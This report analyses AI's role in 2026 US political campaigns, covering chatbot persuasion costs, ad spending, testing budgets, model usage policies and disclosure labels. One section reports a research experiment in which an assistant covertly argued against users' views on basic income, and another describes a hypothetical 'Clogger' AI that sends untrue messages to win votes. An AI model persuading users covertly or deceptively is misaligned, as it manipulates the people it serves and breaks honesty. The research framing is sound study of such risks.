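The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues discounted the video's survey effect but not the chatbot's, as they acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an ad that YouTube viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 percent. At 14 percent, the ad has an effect of 0.7 points and costs about $7 per vote.

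Seven dollars is far too low for the cost of a real vote, given the estimates of $70 for online ads in 2020 and $200 for television in Senate races. The calculation counts anyone who changes their mind about tuition as a vote, and it assumes an ordinary ad has the same effect as a three-minute video. Both simplifications lower the estimated cost per vote for ads, and the first also lowers it for chatbots.

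A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing an ad once, so it has to gain 48 to 74 times as many votes to be as good a buy. In the 2025 comparison, conversations had 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of campaign videos. Conversations should lose less of their effect outside a survey, because people who type answers are paying attention and many people who are shown an ad are not. But even if a conversation is twice as persuasive and loses nothing, it is the better buy only if ads keep less than about 3 to 4 percent of their survey effect. All but the most pessimistic experts probably expected ads to keep more than that.

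The cost per vote also rises quickly if the conversation's effect is smaller or fades.

| Effect that lasts until the election | At $2.39 per conversation | At $3.68 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points, as Chen and colleagues assumed | $48 | $74 |
| 2.5 points, as in the 2024 candidate conversations, with no fading | $96 | $147 |
| 1 point, the same effect after 60 percent of it fades | $239 | $368 |
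| 0.7 points, the median expert's discount applied to 5 points | $341 | $526 |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a general election, because it uses the effect of conversations about candidates and assumes that it fades about as much as the effect of the British conversations did in a month. If one point on the 100-point preference scale translates to one percentage point of votes, conversations in that row cost somewhat more per vote than television's $200. To match television, a conversation would need to produce a lasting gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points.

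Conversations are also hard to buy in large numbers. In the paid Meta trial, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, under 1 percent, wrote at least two messages. If the state legislative candidate from the earlier examples showed that ad to 200,000 voters, about 1,770 would have a conversation. The campaign would gain about 88 votes if each conversation had an effect of 5 points, or 18 if the effect were 1 point. An ordinary video with a half-point effect would gain 1,000 votes from the same 200,000 people. Recruiting through Prolific would reach even fewer voters, because it has about 110,000 active users in the United States and perhaps 85 of them are among those 200,000.

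### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Somebody who controls a popular chatbot wouldn't have to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what such a person could achieve in a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 of them entered the experiment at random in one of three groups:

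- For one group, the assistant covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.
- Another group used the same assistant without that instruction.
- The last group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers gave the covert arguments a lot of help. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks, they added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested financial questions on the home screen.

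In the covert group, 40 percent of people never saw basic income mentioned. Over the eight weeks, covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.069, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everybody $1,500 a month, covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

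Timing explains part of the gap. Participants were surveyed immediately after the open conversation, whereas the covert arguments were spread over weeks and their effect had time to fade. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. If the effect of the open conversation faded as it did in the British conversations, about 0.14 would be left after a month, still four times the overall covert effect.

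Low exposure doesn't explain the rest. Attributing the whole covert effect to the people who heard the arguments raises it only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some users also noticed, and the covert group found the assistant slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

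For a campaign, the experiment is mainly evidence about attention. It suggests that voters will rarely bring up politics with a candidate's chatbot on their own. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

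A campaign might still succeed by paying people for an open conversation. The last group in the experiment had more or less that arrangement, and their opinions shifted a lot. But these people had already spent three months as paid participants, so their willingness to talk is weak evidence of what it would cost to recruit strangers. The researchers also didn't measure how long the open conversation's effect lasted, and they measured opinions about basic income rather than votes. They expect covert persuasion to have smaller effects in a prominent election, and the same probably applies to open conversations.

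### Candidates' chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns tried conversations in the 2026 midterms, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots that imitate a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion lets clients set up such bots, said many of his clients were running for office. The bots record what each voter asks for, and campaigns use this in later messages. People in the political texting business disagreed about whether that will change much, since many voters find campaign texts annoying whoever writes them. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were still experimenting, mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

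None of the experiments above tested such a bot on a campaign's own voters, so any estimate of its value depends on a guess about how many people would reply. Suppose a text costs 3 cents to send. If one voter in a hundred starts a conversation, the campaign pays $3 per conversation, about what Chen and colleagues paid on Meta. If one in twenty does, it pays 60 cents. At that price, if conversations had a lasting effect of 1 point, each vote would cost about $65 including computing, which is less than with television ads.

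Conversations are probably less persuasive by text message. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the models lost about 30 percent of their effect when the researchers held them to roughly 50 words a message and made them reply at human speed. Under those limits, they only tied with coached debaters. The voters who answer a candidate's text are probably mostly supporters, who need little persuading but may be willing to donate, volunteer or vote early.

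A conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68, about as much as a survey respondent in an ad test, and the replies also show the campaign a named voter's concerns in the voter's own words. The campaign then doesn't have to guess which message suits that voter, although the people who answer are a poor sample of the district.

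## Has campaign money moved from reach to variant testing?

Campaign money hasn't visibly moved from reach to variant testing, at least in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than ever on showing ads. More campaigns test their ads than a few years ago, but tests cost so little compared with airtime that campaigns could run many times more of them without changing any published total.

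Campaigns' earlier shift to digital spending showed up in federal filings. *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* (Fowler, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) cites research on those filings that put digital spending at $43 million for the 2004 cycle and $2.4 billion for 2020. If campaigns have made a comparable shift to testing, testing firms should be receiving more of their money, and advertisers should be running more versions of each ad and spending less on each version.

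In the earlier calculations, a $1 million campaign with free variants did best by spending 8 percent of its budget on testing. If all political advertisers together had spent 5 percent of their 2026 budgets on testing, and the $12.06 billion they spent on showing ads was the other 95 percent, testing would have cost about $635 million. At $2.50 per respondent, that would buy 254 million completed questionnaires, almost one for every adult in the United States. To supply them all, the 110,000 or so active American users of the survey site Prolific would each have had to complete about 2,300. Testing on that scale would be hard to miss, and nobody seems to have reported it.

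But a campaign that tests well has reason to buy more airtime, because a better ad makes each dollar of airtime worth more. Hewitt and colleagues call experiments a complement to campaign spending for this reason. Growth in airtime therefore isn't evidence against testing, and airtime totals alone can't show whether money has moved from reach to testing.

### Where the $12.06 billion went

Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 election cycle, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) uses data from the tracking firm AdImpact to put the total 8 percent above 2024 and at about three times 2018. It was the first midterm to outspend a presidential cycle. Spending was about 36 percent higher than the $8.9 billion AdImpact gives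 for 2022.

Some press reports give smaller totals because they appeared earlier. *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion* (Katz, 2026) was published a week before the election and included airtime that advertisers had booked but not yet used. None of these figures are adjusted for inflation, which at 3 percent a year would account for most of the growth since 2024 and about a third of the growth since 2022.

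| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $8.9 billion | $11.2 billion | $12.06 billion |
| Broadcast television | 49% | 48% | about 48% |
| Connected TV | 12% | 21% | about 22% |
| Online platforms | 13% | 13% | about 14% |
| Cable, radio and satellite | 25% | 18% | about 16% |

Online platforms here include Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. YouTube watched in a smart TV app counts as connected TV. The shares for 2022 and 2024 combine AdImpact figures published by The Current, an advertising news site, with figures from Kinetiq Political Insights' *2026 Political Media Forecast* (2026). Where both firms give a number, the two numbers differ by up to a tenth.

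The 2026 shares of political ad spending are estimates. AdImpact data in Katz's *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* (2026) put broadcast and cable at about 61 percent through October 28, down from nearly 72 percent in the whole 2022 cycle. Almost half of the money went to local stations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Broadcast TV Remains King for Political Ads* (2026). AdImpact's June forecast, reported in Barrett Media's *2026 Political Advertising to Reach Record $11.6 Billion, AdImpact Forecast Shows*, gave online platforms 14 percent and radio and satellite about 3 percent. If those forecasts were right, connected TV took about 22 of the 39 percent that didn't go to broadcast and cable.

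All of this money paid for reach. Broadcast television, which shows the same ad to everybody watching in a market, got about $5.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in 2022. The main change was in connected TV, which more than doubled its income and overtook cable. Campaigns can aim connected TV ads at households on their own lists and tailor the ads to them, so this is a shift towards targeting, but they still pay for each showing.

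Cheap variants probably didn't cause this shift. Connected TV and online platforms, which can both show different ads to different people, together received 26 percent of the money in 2022, 34 percent in 2024 and about 36 percent in 2026. Most of the increase came before 2025, while political ads made with AI still barely existed. The comparison with 2024 is rough because presidential and midterm cycles differ in other ways, but 2022 and 2026 are both midterm years.

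Online platforms are the cheapest place to compare versions of an ad, but their share of campaign spending has hardly changed. House candidates spent $53.8 million on Meta and Google in the 2024 cycle, the same as in 2022, according to Fowler and colleagues. Senate candidates spent $101 million, up from $95.8 million. Even Donald Trump's campaign, which ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook ads in 2016, cut its spending on Meta and Google from $276 million in the 2020 cycle to $89 million in 2024. From July 22, 2024 to election day, television and radio accounted for 78 percent of the Trump campaign's spending on television, radio, Meta and Google, compared with 58 percent for Kamala Harris's campaign. Some of Trump's online money may have gone to streaming, which these figures exclude.

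### Ads made with AI

The Wesleyan Media Project, the university group that tracks political advertising, published three counts of AI-made ads in 2026.

| Count | AI-made ads | Spending on showing them | Average per ad | Republican share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $600,000 | 70% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | $490,000 | 80% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | $620,000 | 81% |

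*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads for the whole 2024 cycle. The $137 million is still only about 1.1 percent of the $12.06 billion total. The true share was higher, perhaps 1.5 percent, because the count of AI-made ads ended three weeks before the election, while the total includes later spending.

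This money also counts as reach. The group uses AdImpact's estimate of spending on each ad on the list, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Producing the ads would add less than 3 percent to that spending, even at the conventional $15,000 per ad.

The list is certainly incomplete, and it misses the uses that matter most here. The researchers find ads through AI disclaimers, news reports, and visible signs of AI-made pictures or faked footage. They can recognise a video of a candidate doing something that never happened. But if a consultant has a model write thirty scripts, tests them and films the best one with a human crew, the finished ad looks like any other. The method also depends partly on advertisers disclosing their use of AI, and the share of listed ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 percent in May to 27 percent in October.

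If cheap production had led campaigns to split their money among many variants, average spending per ad should have fallen, but the table shows no clear fall. This is weak evidence, because reporters and researchers are more likely to notice ads that air often, and because the average rises over time as advertisers keep paying to show ads already on the list.

Republican advertisers spent about $121 million on AI-made ads. That was 88 percent of all spending on such ads and 2.2 percent of the $5.51 billion Republicans spent on advertising. Democratic advertisers spent at most $16 million on AI-made ads, about 0.3 percent of their $5.11 billion. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Fortune that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads, partly because party leaders support the AI industry.

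Even the groups keenest on AI seem to have made few AI ads each. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that by April the Republican Party's Senate committee had used AI to make more than half a dozen spots against Democrats. Republicans told Axios that these ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. That suggests they were saving on production, which campaigns can do without testing message variants.

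### More races with tests, but little money

The best public evidence on testing comes from one company, Swayable. It tested ads for Democratic candidates in 6 of the 30 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2018 (20 percent) and in 20 of 36 in 2022 (56 percent). It also tested ads in every Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. Hewitt and colleagues published these figures and describe them as a lower bound on testing because Swayable has competitors.

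The trend has probably continued. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the company ran tests for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025, and mentions thousands of messages and ads tested over the past year. This is a vendor's marketing text, and it gives no exact counts. "Battleground" may also cover different races from "toss-up", so the claim can't serve as a third point in the earlier series.

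The number of tested races shows how widely campaigns have adopted testing, but it is a poor measure of how much they spend on it. The Swayable archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed covers 51 campaigns and about 498,000 respondents. At $2.50 per respondent, the price in their simulation, those tests would have cost about $1.25 million, or $24,000 per campaign. Political advertisers spent about $4 billion in 2018. If other firms had sold a hundred times as many tests, the cost would have been only about 3 percent of that year's advertising spending.

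Newer figures suggest similarly small sums. If the "thousands" of messages and ads that Swayable mentions were 5,000, and 500 people saw each one, the tests would have cost about $6 million, or 0.05 percent of the $12.06 billion, and some of them were for campaigns in other countries. If campaigns had spent $100,000 on testing in each of 36 toss-up House races, the total would have been $3.6 million, compared with the more than $2.4 billion that advertisers spent on House races in 2026. Testing could therefore spread to every competitive race in the country without noticeably changing where the money goes.

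Campaigns thus seem to spend far less on testing than the simulation implies they should, which is over a tenth of the media budget, including the cost of making the ads. They may be losing votes as a result. But they may also doubt that the ad that does best in a survey will do best on the air, which is reasonable because there is little evidence on whether it will.

In 2026, 83 percent of respondents to the American Association of Political Consultants' survey used AI at work every week, up from 59 percent the year before. Nearly half used it several times a day. Greenwood lists tasks such as drafting scripts, cutting voiceovers, analysing data and writing fundraising emails. A consultant who asks a chatbot to shorten a script once a week counts as a weekly user, so the survey can't show whether firms make more variants than before or test them.

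Republicans paid for most of the known AI-made ads, while Swayable's published figures cover tests for Democrats. Republican campaigns may test just as much through other companies, but the published data don't show it. So nobody outside the campaigns can tell whether the advertisers with the most AI-made ads choose among them by testing or by instinct.

### What filings and ad libraries leave out

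Federal candidates must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, and anyone can search the records for payments to testing companies, but the total is only a minimum for what campaigns spend on testing. Campaigns have to name each vendor they pay more than $200 in an election cycle and state a purpose, but they generally don't have to list the companies that vendor hires. If a campaign pays its media consultant $2 million and the consultant spends $50,000 of it on tests, the filing shows only the $2 million. A pollster who tests messages as part of a larger contract may appear under "polling" or "research".

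Many of the biggest buyers are not candidates. Issue groups accounted for $3.25 billion of the $5.51 billion that Republicans spent on ads in 2026. Some of these groups are nonprofits that report to the commission only what they spend on election messages, not what they spend on the research behind them. Candidates for governor or a state legislature report to state agencies, each with its own rules. Adding up testing across all these records would take a lot of work and would still miss whatever consultants bought for their clients.

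The ad libraries of Meta and Google, public databases of the political ads on their platforms, could show whether campaigns run more versions than they used to. Nobody appears to have published a careful count comparing similar campaigns in 2022 and 2026. Counting versions would be difficult because Meta lets advertisers upload several headlines and pictures for its software to combine, so one library entry can contain many versions. The libraries also don't cover television, texts or mail, and outside groups don't have to label which candidate an ad concerns.

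The number of ad versions a campaign runs doesn't show whether anyone compared them. A campaign may run forty ads for forty counties without testing any of them, or it may test forty ads on survey respondents and run only the winner, in which case the ad library would show a single ad.

Some testing can't appear in any account as a separate cost. The cost of an A/B test on Facebook, for example, is included in the roughly $1.6 billion that advertisers spent on online platforms. Simulated respondents cost so little that campaigns could use them to test many more variants while spending less on testing, and an outsider looking only at spending would wrongly conclude that campaigns had lost interest in testing.

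The record therefore supports only the conclusion that campaigns did not move a noticeable share of their money from reach to testing in 2026. They may still have tested many more variants than in 2022, but the public accounts can't show whether they did.

### Fundraising tests pay for themselves

Fundraising is different because a campaign can count the donations within hours. The British petition experiments suggest that the email that raises the most money from supporters may do nothing for undecided voters.

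A fundraising test is nearly free because the campaign would have emailed these people anyway, and some of those who get a weaker version still give. Suppose a campaign has a million addresses and one recipient in a thousand gives $30. It sends ten versions to 20,000 people each, then sends the one that raised the most to the remaining 800,000. If the versions' true response rates have a standard deviation of a fifth of their average, the formula for picking a winner gives an expected gain of about 20 percent, or about 160 extra donations from the 800,000, worth about $4,900. At $200 per vote, that would pay for enough television advertising to win about 25 votes.

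Language models make the ten versions cheaper to write, but the size of the list limits how many versions are worth testing. If the campaign divides the same 200,000 test recipients among a hundred versions, each version goes to 2,000 people and brings in about two donations. The expected gain falls to 14 percent because the ranking is mostly luck. A candidate for a state legislature with 10,000 addresses can't do this kind of test, because ten versions sent to 200 people each would bring in about two donations altogether.

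Campaigns have less room for error with text messages because they pay for each one. At 3 cents per text and one $30 donation per thousand texts, a million texts cost $30,000 and raise $30,000. The campaign then profits only if it chooses a better message or a better list. This may explain why the Republican Senate committee uses AI to identify new small donors as well as to make ads.

There is little good evidence on how much money machine-written appeals raise. In March 2023, the New York Times reported that the Democratic Party had begun testing AI for first drafts of fundraising messages, and that these often did better than messages written entirely by people. Tech for Campaigns, which provides digital help to Democratic candidates, later reported that emails drafted with AI raised several times as much money per hour of staff work. That is the group's own figure, and it mostly measures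 speed. If a writer produces four emails in the time one used to take, and each raises as much as before, the money raised per hour quadruples although no email is any better.

The stronger evidence that a model can raise more money than people can is the Save the Children experiment, but that involved live text conversations for a charity, with paid participants. A campaign with a large list could find out for its own emails in an afternoon by sending a randomly chosen half of the list a message written by its staff and the other half one written by a model, then counting the donations from each half. To detect a difference between response rates of 0.10 and 0.12 percent with the usual 80 percent power, the test would need about 430,000 people in each half, so only a national campaign or party committee is likely to have enough addresses.

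Fundraising also complicates the spending totals. In 2020, 46 percent of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations, so a good part of the money spent on online platforms goes to finding donors rather than winning votes. Fowler and colleagues trained software on hand-labelled ads from 2020 and 2022, and it found 93 percent of the fundraising ads while rarely mislabelling others. Anyone who counts versions in the ad libraries should remove fundraising ads first. Otherwise a campaign that tests fifty donation appeals and one persuasion ad would appear to be testing persuasion heavily.

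## What do rules and voters' reactions add to the cost of a variant?

In most of the United States, rules and voters' reactions add almost nothing to the cost of text that a model drafts and a person approves. They may add enough to the cost of realistic AI video to cancel the savings on production. Some rules raise the cost of every variant, some limit the groups a campaign can address, and a few bar campaigns from a channel.

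### Places and weeks without online ads

Meta and Google, the two biggest sellers of online advertising, stopped selling political ads in the European Union instead of adapting their systems to Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. The regulation makes sellers label political ads and disclose who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target these ads online only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. According to Google's *Political content*, the company's ban covers any ad designed to influence an election, voting behaviour or the passing of a law, so it also excludes groups that campaign on issues. European parties can still tailor letters and emails, but they have lost the easiest way to show different versions to different people.

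A few American states have had the same effect on a smaller scale. Google refuses ads for state and local elections in Maryland and Washington, and Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* bars them in Washington. A candidate for the Washington legislature can't buy ads from either company, but one in Maryland can still use Facebook.

When a campaign loses a channel, its added cost is the difference in price between that channel and the next cheapest one. If the state legislative candidate who pays 50 cents per voter reached has to switch to an equally effective channel that costs 60 cents, the same $100,000 reaches about 167,000 voters instead of 200,000 and gains 833 votes instead of 1,000.

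Meta also bars new political ads from its platforms in the last week before a US election, but ads that at least one person has already seen can keep running (Meta, 2026). Cheap variants make this rule less restrictive, because a campaign can write fifty ads in advance for events that might happen and pay for one showing of each, though somebody still has to approve all fifty.

### Ads that Google won't aim

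Google lets US campaigns choose who sees an election ad only by place, age, gender and context, such as the topic of a video or the words of a search. Campaigns can't upload a list of voters or select people by their interests. These limits don't affect a campaign that tailors by age, like the one that sends video A to the retired and video B to everyone else.

Suppose the two groups were Democrats and Republicans, with the same effects as before. Google doesn't let the campaign select voters by party, so the campaign has to use ZIP codes instead. If half the voters live in ZIP codes where 70 percent belong to the group that prefers A, and the other half live where 30 percent do, choosing a video by ZIP code gains 130 more votes than sending everybody A. Tailoring with accurate individual data would gain 400. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, choosing by ZIP code gains only 40 votes, too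 few to pay for the extra testing.

*What Google's targeting ban has meant in practice*, by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political ads, compared Joe Biden's ads on Google's YouTube with those on Facebook. His YouTube ads resembled television commercials and were aimed at places where his voters were concentrated. On Facebook, which allowed much narrower targeting, more of the ads asked people to sign up, donate or volunteer. The group argues that Google's limits favour wealthy campaigns that can afford to advertise to everybody.

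### Which models a campaign may use

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits the use that makes variants cheap. Campaigns may not use its models to produce emails, texts or personalised ads at scale, or messages for particular individuals or segments, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent." They also may not use the models to decide which voters should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. They may use them for internal memos, data analysis, slogan ideas and speeches that a person will deliver. The company says these limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) applies the ban to images and video too, and rules out political ads on the company's own platform.

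Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on political uses. In 2025, it replaced broad limits with narrower ones because users had complained that the old rules got in the way of policy research and political writing. The new rules still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data." *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms, no longer includes that prohibition. Campaigns that used Claude to tailor messages to individual voters during the midterms were therefore still breaking the rules.

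The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin. It also bars false political information and undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appear to come from a real candidate. To be safe, a campaign might add a line such as "Written with AI" to its texts. Texting companies usually bill in segments of 160 characters, so that line could push a 150-character message into a second segment. At 3 cents a segment, that would add $6,000 to the cost of texting 200,000 voters, far more than the cost of generating the text with a model.

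Other companies' rules vary. In June 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) noted that the search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy. The terms for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, forbid disinformation. Meta has been stricter about the AI tools in its advertising system, which it barred advertisers from using for ads about elections, politics or social issues (Fortune, 2023). Meta's current policy on political ads doesn't repeat that bar, and its disclosure rules mention only other companies' AI tools.

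These rules add little to the price of a variant as long as one capable model remains available. Under the same assumptions as before, a 400-token email costs under 3 cents with GPT-6 Sol and about 10 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, so a campaign that switches to Claude to comply with OpenAI's rule pays less than $4 more for fifty emails.

The rules may also be easy to break. When the Mozilla Foundation tested an earlier OpenAI ban on campaign material aimed at particular groups, it produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on October 14, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again described misuse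 as rare. These figures mainly describe people typing into the Claude app, whereas a firm writing messages in bulk would probably connect its own software to the model.

For a firm like that, the larger risk is losing its account in October. Rijo points out that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old policy referred to learning of one. A vendor can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready.

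### What a label costs

Labelling rules apply mostly to pictures and sound. Google requires campaigns to disclose realistic synthetic images, video and audio in election ads, but not AI-drafted text. Meta has a similar rule, which covers, for example, a realistic video of a real person doing something they never did. A campaign declares such content when it submits the ad, and Google adds the label itself in some formats, including video ads on YouTube. Since June 2026, Meta has also used software to detect media made with other companies' AI tools, but it puts the resulting "AI Info" label behind a menu, where few viewers are likely to look.

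According to Greenwood, thirty states require some form of disclaimer on political ads with AI content, and no federal law does. A campaign pays the same to find out what a state requires whether it runs two variants or two hundred, but a national committee that advertises in ten states has to do this ten times.

Only 27 percent of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan list carried a disclaimer by October. The other 73 percent didn't necessarily break the law, because twenty states require no disclaimer and the laws in the other thirty don't all cover the same content. Still, most advertisers who used AI avoided any loss of voter support a label might cause.

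The effect of a label seems to depend on what it is attached to. Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The argument moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive it was, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

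Researchers at New York University found that AI disclaimers on campaign videos lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran the ad. In 2024, they showed more than 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with a disclaimer and some without. On attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker instead of the target. The effect would probably be smaller for real candidates, because viewers had little else to judge the fictional ones by.

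A campaign can estimate how much a label would have to weaken AI-made ads before paying people to make its ads became the better choice. In the calculation with a spread of 0.51, a $1 million campaign gained 17 percent fewer votes when each variant cost $15,000 than when variants were free. It would therefore do better to pay people if a label reduced the effect of every AI-made ad by more than 17 percent. The threshold is 11 percent for a $5 million campaign and about 21 percent for a $500,000 campaign. Richer campaigns have more reason to avoid labelled ads because production takes up a smaller share of their budgets.

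### Fabricated scenes and drafted words

In October 2026, a foundation linked to the American Association of Political Consultants published a survey of likely voters. According to Greenwood, 95 percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent rejected a cloned voice of the campaign's own candidate, even though the candidate could approve every word.

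The survey covered what campaigns should be allowed to do, so it doesn't measure how many votes such an ad loses. People may condemn a practice in general and still believe an ad that uses it, or not notice that the ad uses it. The survey question would also have only partly covered Ken Paxton's video of James Talarico, because the video used remarks that Talarico had really made.

Democrats bet that voters would punish Republicans for using AI-generated ads. In October, the Washington Post reported that Democrats were avoiding such ads and presenting the Republican ones as a sign that the party doesn't care about the truth, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). If this worked, the damage to Republicans didn't depend on how many variants they made, because one notorious video could have made viewers doubt everything else the candidate ran,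 including ads made entirely by people. No experiment seems to have measured whether it worked, and the election result can't show this either, because too many other things differed between the parties.

Democrats may have lost few votes by avoiding AI-made ads. If a $1 million campaign tests thirty model-written scripts as rough AI-made cuts and pays a human crew $15,000 to film the winner, it gains about 8,100 votes. That is about 140 fewer than if it aired the AI version, provided the script that wins as a rough cut also wins as a finished ad. The finished ad contains no synthetic media, so it normally needs no label and gives opponents no synthetic footage to attack.

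Voters can rarely tell that a model drafted an email or a script, and the platforms' labelling rules don't cover such drafting. Consultants in both parties use AI for this kind of work, although Greenwood reports that more Republicans than Democrats use it daily. A clumsy or inaccurate message can still annoy readers, much as it would if a person had written it.

### Everyone can read the variants

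Meta keeps political ads in its public library for seven years, and the library has more than 18 million US entries. A senator elected in 2026 will face voters again in 2032 with every Facebook variant from the first campaign still in the library. Google has stopped selling political ads in the EU, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates EU Political Content Policy For September 2025* says that earlier EU election ads stay in Google's public archive, subject to its retention rules.

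This matters most to campaigns that tailor by issue or promise. A promise to cut property tax might contradict a promise to raise school spending, while a leaflet about prescription prices doesn't contradict one about property tax. The number of pairs that could clash grows much faster than the number of variants. Ten variants make 45 pairs and 200 make 19,900. If each pair independently had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one would be under half a percent with ten variants and about 86 percent with 200.

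Finding contradictions among a campaign's ads used to take a patient researcher. Now an opponent or reporter can have a model read 200 ads of 400 tokens each for about 20 cents at GPT-6 Sol's listed prices. The campaign can and should run the same check before publishing, although a model may miss a contradiction that only people who know the district would recognise.

Suppose a news story about contradictory promises loses the candidate one point among 200,000 voters, or 2,000 votes. Tailoring that gains 400 votes is then worth the risk only if the chance of such a story is below 20 percent. Letters and texts are safer because no public ad library collects them, but any recipient can still photograph one and send it to a reporter. A campaign can avoid most of this risk by testing many variants on survey respondents and showing everyone the winner, because the losing versions then never appear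 in an ad library.

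## Why do forecasts of large effects and measurements of small ones disagree?

Forecasts of large effects mostly start from how an AI-written message affects a person who reads it. Measurements of small effects mostly capture what such a message adds for a campaign that already has a good general ad, struggles to get voters' attention and faces an opponent who also advertises. Much of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts and measurements use the same assumptions.

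### What the forecasters expect

In the 2023 Scientific American article *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined Clogger, a machine whose only goal is to make its candidate win. Clogger would write separate messages for every voter, learn by trial and error which ones changed votes, and adjust to each voter's replies throughout the campaign. The messages need not be true or even political. For example, Clogger might send sports news to the opponent's likely voters to bury the opponent's messages. The opponent would then need a similar machine, called Dogger, and the campaign with the better machine would win.

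Fung and Lessig's argument about Clogger is mainly about incentives, and they don't estimate how many votes it would gain. Their only figure is in a sample disclaimer, which says the message will raise a voter's chance of voting for "Sam Jones" by 0.0002%. The number is presumably made up, but it is surprisingly small. In 2020 Acronym's campaign showed each matched voter an average of 754 ads. If each ad added 0.0002 percentage points, together they would add 0.15 points, about the same as the 0.13 points that field experiments found for contact late in a general election. If each message were a text that cost 3 cents to send, a vote would cost $15,000. Clogger therefore needs free delivery as well as free writing, and language models have made only the writing nearly free.

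Simchon and colleagues found that people rate an ad as more persuasive when it fits how open they are to new experiences. They then simulated 100,000 people seeing such ads and estimated that going from a typical fit to a perfect one would persuade 2,490 more people, while going from the worst fit to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They argued that this could change election results, because fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

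Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are more careful. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots could persuade voters more cheaply than ads. They saw no substantial threat yet, because campaigns can't easily get many people to talk to a chatbot, but expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) reports that the latest models moved opinions about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran that comparison, warned that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks this advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but that AI's persuasive ability is much harder to judge than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

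### What the sceptics reply

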